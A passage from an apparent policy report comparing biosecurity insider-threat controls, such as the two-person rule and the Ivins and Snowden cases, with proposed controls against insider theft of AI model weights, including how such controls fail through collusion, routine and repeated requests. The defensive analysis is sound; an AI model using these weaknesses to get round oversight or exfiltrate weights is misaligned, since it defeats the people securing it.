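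Colleagues can report only what they recognise as worrying. NSABB's list of warning signs includes working at odd hours without a reason and doing lab work that doesn't match the official project. Ivins's door records showed him working odd hours. NSABB recommended several reporting channels, anonymous where possible, with protection for both the person who reports and the person accused. These recommendations are sensible, but no such system is known to have stopped a theft from a lab.

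### How the two-person rule works

In nuclear weapons custody, nobody may be alone with a weapon. The definition the National Research Council quotes requires at least two authorised people, each able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step. They must stand where they can see the task and enforce the rule on each other until they leave the area. In practice, one person works while the other watches.

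Labs use the same name for several looser arrangements:

- Two people do separate work in the same room.
- One person helps the other with a difficult procedure.
- One person works alone while a colleague outside keeps in touch by camera or voice.
- Two people must be present to open the stored stocks, a requirement that Cole, in *Overview of DoD Biological Select Agent and Toxin Policies*, lists for military labs.

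According to the Council, labs nearly always adopted these arrangements for safety, so that someone could call for help after an accident. A colleague busy with another experiment may do that well and still not notice wrongdoing.

### What is known about whether it works

The published assessments are mostly expert judgements. The Defense Science Board spent six weeks visiting labs and hearing briefings, but did not observe staff at work. It concluded that neither the two-person rule nor video monitoring was effective as labs then used them. Lab rooms are cramped, and a thief can see when the second person's back is turned.

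The board judged that a second person would very probably notice someone turning an agent into a weapon, which takes time and special equipment, but would probably not notice the theft of a small sample. Ebright's claim that pairing and cameras would have prevented the anthrax letters is therefore plausible if Ivins dried the spores in his lab, but much weaker if he took a drop and did the rest of the work elsewhere.

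The directors of all the major US BSL-4 labs opposed the two-person rule. They argued that a person who enters containment only to watch adds distraction and time pressure, which make accidents more likely (LeDuc, Anderson and colleagues, 2009, *Potential Impact of a 2-Person Security Rule on BioSafety Level 4 Laboratory*). They preferred cameras combined with freezers that record who opens them. *Biosafety Level-4 Laboratories in Europe* reports that European scientists also strongly opposed the rule.

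LeDuc and colleagues described the camera monitors as well-trained staff, while the Defense Science Board described banks of screens that non-experts occasionally looked at. Neither group presented test results, and the directors would have had to work under the rule. The directors' safety argument is still reasonable for people in pressurised suits.

Requiring a second person to approve access to weights does not expose that person to a virus, because an engineer can approve a colleague's request from a desk. The approver may also see more than a lab observer would, because software can display which file someone wants, how large it is and where it will go. But both settings create time pressure. NSABB noted that lab workers may feel they are inconveniencing the second person, and an approver who knows that a colleague is waiting may hurry too.

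The closest test comes from the data centres of the National Security Agency (NSA). Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, took about 1.5 million sensitive documents. The agency responded with 40 security measures, including two-person access to its data centres and machine rooms, and by June 2015 it had told Congress that 34 were complete. The Department of Defense Inspector General examined seven of the measures at four sites and reported in August 2016. Auditors saw unlocked server racks at three of the four sites. The NSA had no guidance on managing keys, did not supervise people well enough inside the rooms and had not reduced its number of privileged users. Defense One (2019) reported that the agency's own watchdog had again found rooms without proper two-person controls.

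The NSA struggled to apply the rule even though it had just suffered a famous insider theft. The audits show how hard the rule is to implement at a data centre, but not how well it works once staff follow it.

### How two people fail together

A two-person rule cannot prevent a theft if both people take part, willingly or not. In Northern Ireland in 2004, a bank required two managers to open its vault. According to Bunn and Sagan, thieves kidnapped both managers' families and left with £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part in the robbery, but a court acquitted him. The rule did make the crime harder, because the thieves had to seize two families.

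Routine is a more ordinary danger. Anthropic suspected that it had made users of Claude Code less careful about reviewing commands.

One person may also defer to the other. Bunn and Sagan warn of a "halo effect", in which managers assume that a well-liked employee is trustworthy. Ivins's two technicians could not describe the flask of anthrax he kept. Either of them, as his second person, would probably have accepted whatever he said he was doing. Neither would have qualified under the nuclear definition, which requires each person to be able to recognise a wrong step.

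An employee planning a theft can also take a rejected request to another colleague. If each approver rejects 90% of improper requests, the chance of at least one approval in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. So every rejection should alert the security team.

### What the controls would look like for weights

AI companies already use versions of several of these controls. The table lists a stricter form of each, with an exercise to test whether it works.

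| Lab control | Measure for weights and compute sites | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed external requirements | A government or major customer sets a minimum that the company cannot waive | An outsider checks each item on site |
| Layered barriers | No single password, administrator or supplier can disable two layers | Testers start inside one layer and attack the next |
| Two-person rule | An informed approver from another team for any bulk copy of weights, and two people at any open server rack | The security team submits bogus requests |
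| Access logs | Software and staff on duty review logs as systems write them | An authorised tester makes an unusual download |
| Inventory reconciliation | A register of every copy, checked against the disks and the disks against it | The security team hides an unregistered dummy file |
| Continuing reliability assessment | Access ends within hours of a listed warning sign, on full pay | Staff time how long each badge, login and key keeps working |
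| Outside inspection | Unannounced physical tests of data centres, by inspectors who can halt work at one site | Testers try to enter and connect a drive |
| Protected reporting | Confidential channels open to contractors and cloud staff | Someone files a test report and times the response |

Bogus requests are especially useful because they would provide the missing evidence on how well the two-person rule works. But even if approvers caught all of 20 bogus requests, their true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. They would have to catch about 60 in a row to bring that limit below 5%. Regular tests might also keep approvers alert by making improper requests less rare.

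How quickly access must end depends on how fast data can leave. At 1 gigabit per second, an employee who kept access for four more hours could copy 90% of a two-terabyte model. At 10 megabits per second, the same employee would get less than 1%. A strict egress limit also makes network theft slow enough that somebody has a chance to notice it, as with drying spores in a lab. Four hours is still far too long if the employee can connect a portable drive.

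Employees would find a sudden loss of access less humiliating if it were more common, because their colleagues would not automatically suspect them of wrongdoing. NSABB recommended letting lab workers withdraw temporarily from work with dangerous agents, for example after a death in the family, without penalty and with the reason kept confidential. An AI company could do the same for people with access to weights.

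Developers also need to keep logs long enough to investigate a theft discovered late. The Defense Science Board found that most labs kept video for only 30 to 45 days, although investigators might need it months or years after a theft. Google found Linwei Ding's first uploads about 19 months after he made them. Developers should also store copies of the logs where the administrators whose actions are recorded cannot edit them.

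Physical tests should surprise the guards too. Bunn and Sagan cite a database of insider thefts at guarded, non-nuclear sites, in which guards were responsible for 41% of the thefts.

An order to stop work would be harder to use at an AI company than at a lab, because shutting down the company's servers would immediately cut off its customers, while a suspended lab can keep its pathogens locked in a freezer. Inspectors who could only shut down the whole company would probably never do it. They would need narrower powers, such as suspending one team's access to weights, much as the select agent programme can stop one scientist's work.

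### What the controls cost and who objects

The strongest objections to these costs come from biology. The Defense Science Board judged the long-run cost of the two-person rule excessive, because a lab might need up to four people for each procedure to guarantee cover. It also expected morale to suffer if labs treated everyone as a suspect. NSABB opposed any federal requirement for the rule or for video monitoring, and left both to each lab's risk assessment. Debra Sharpe, who managed compliance at a private research institute, told Lab Manager that the select agent rules were "a huge challenge" and brought no financial benefit.

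Security can also delay the work it is supposed to protect. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* describes how simple tasks become cumbersome at BSL-4, though much of that comes from suits and airlocks, which an AI company doesn't need. The Defense Science Board gave a clearer example of harm from security alone. The Pentagon's labs abroad, which help track outbreaks, had to request exemptions from security rules they could not meet, and the process was too slow for them to respond in time to urgent public health problems.

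If a second person had to approve access to weights, researchers would probably lose much more time waiting than approvers would spend reviewing. Suppose 200 researchers each make two requests a day and each request takes five minutes to review. The reviews would take about four full-time staff. If researchers also waited half an hour for each answer and could do nothing else meanwhile, the company would lose 200 hours a day, equivalent to 25 people. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a company should have approvers on duty rather than ask researchers to find a free colleague. It could also require approval only for copying weights and let staff query a model without a second person.

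Few people in AI have publicly argued that the overall burden of security is too great, perhaps because no company wants to be seen opposing security. The disagreements concern particular measures, such as the egress limits that divided RAND's experts. Volkov and colleagues thought guarded rooms for outside auditors would be a small burden for the security they offer. But this was a guess, because they didn't know whether working in one would cut an auditor's productivity by 20% or by a factor of ten.

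Relying on cloud providers makes these controls harder to apply. An AI company cannot send unannounced testers into a building it does not own, order the provider's technicians to work in pairs or search every disk there for copies of its weights. It has to negotiate these rights with the provider, which is sometimes a rival in AI and has other customers in the same building to protect. Using fewer providers would leave fewer sites to test, but each remaining provider could then negotiate tougher terms. A company could avoid the problem by building its own data centres, but that would cost far more than anything else these controls require.
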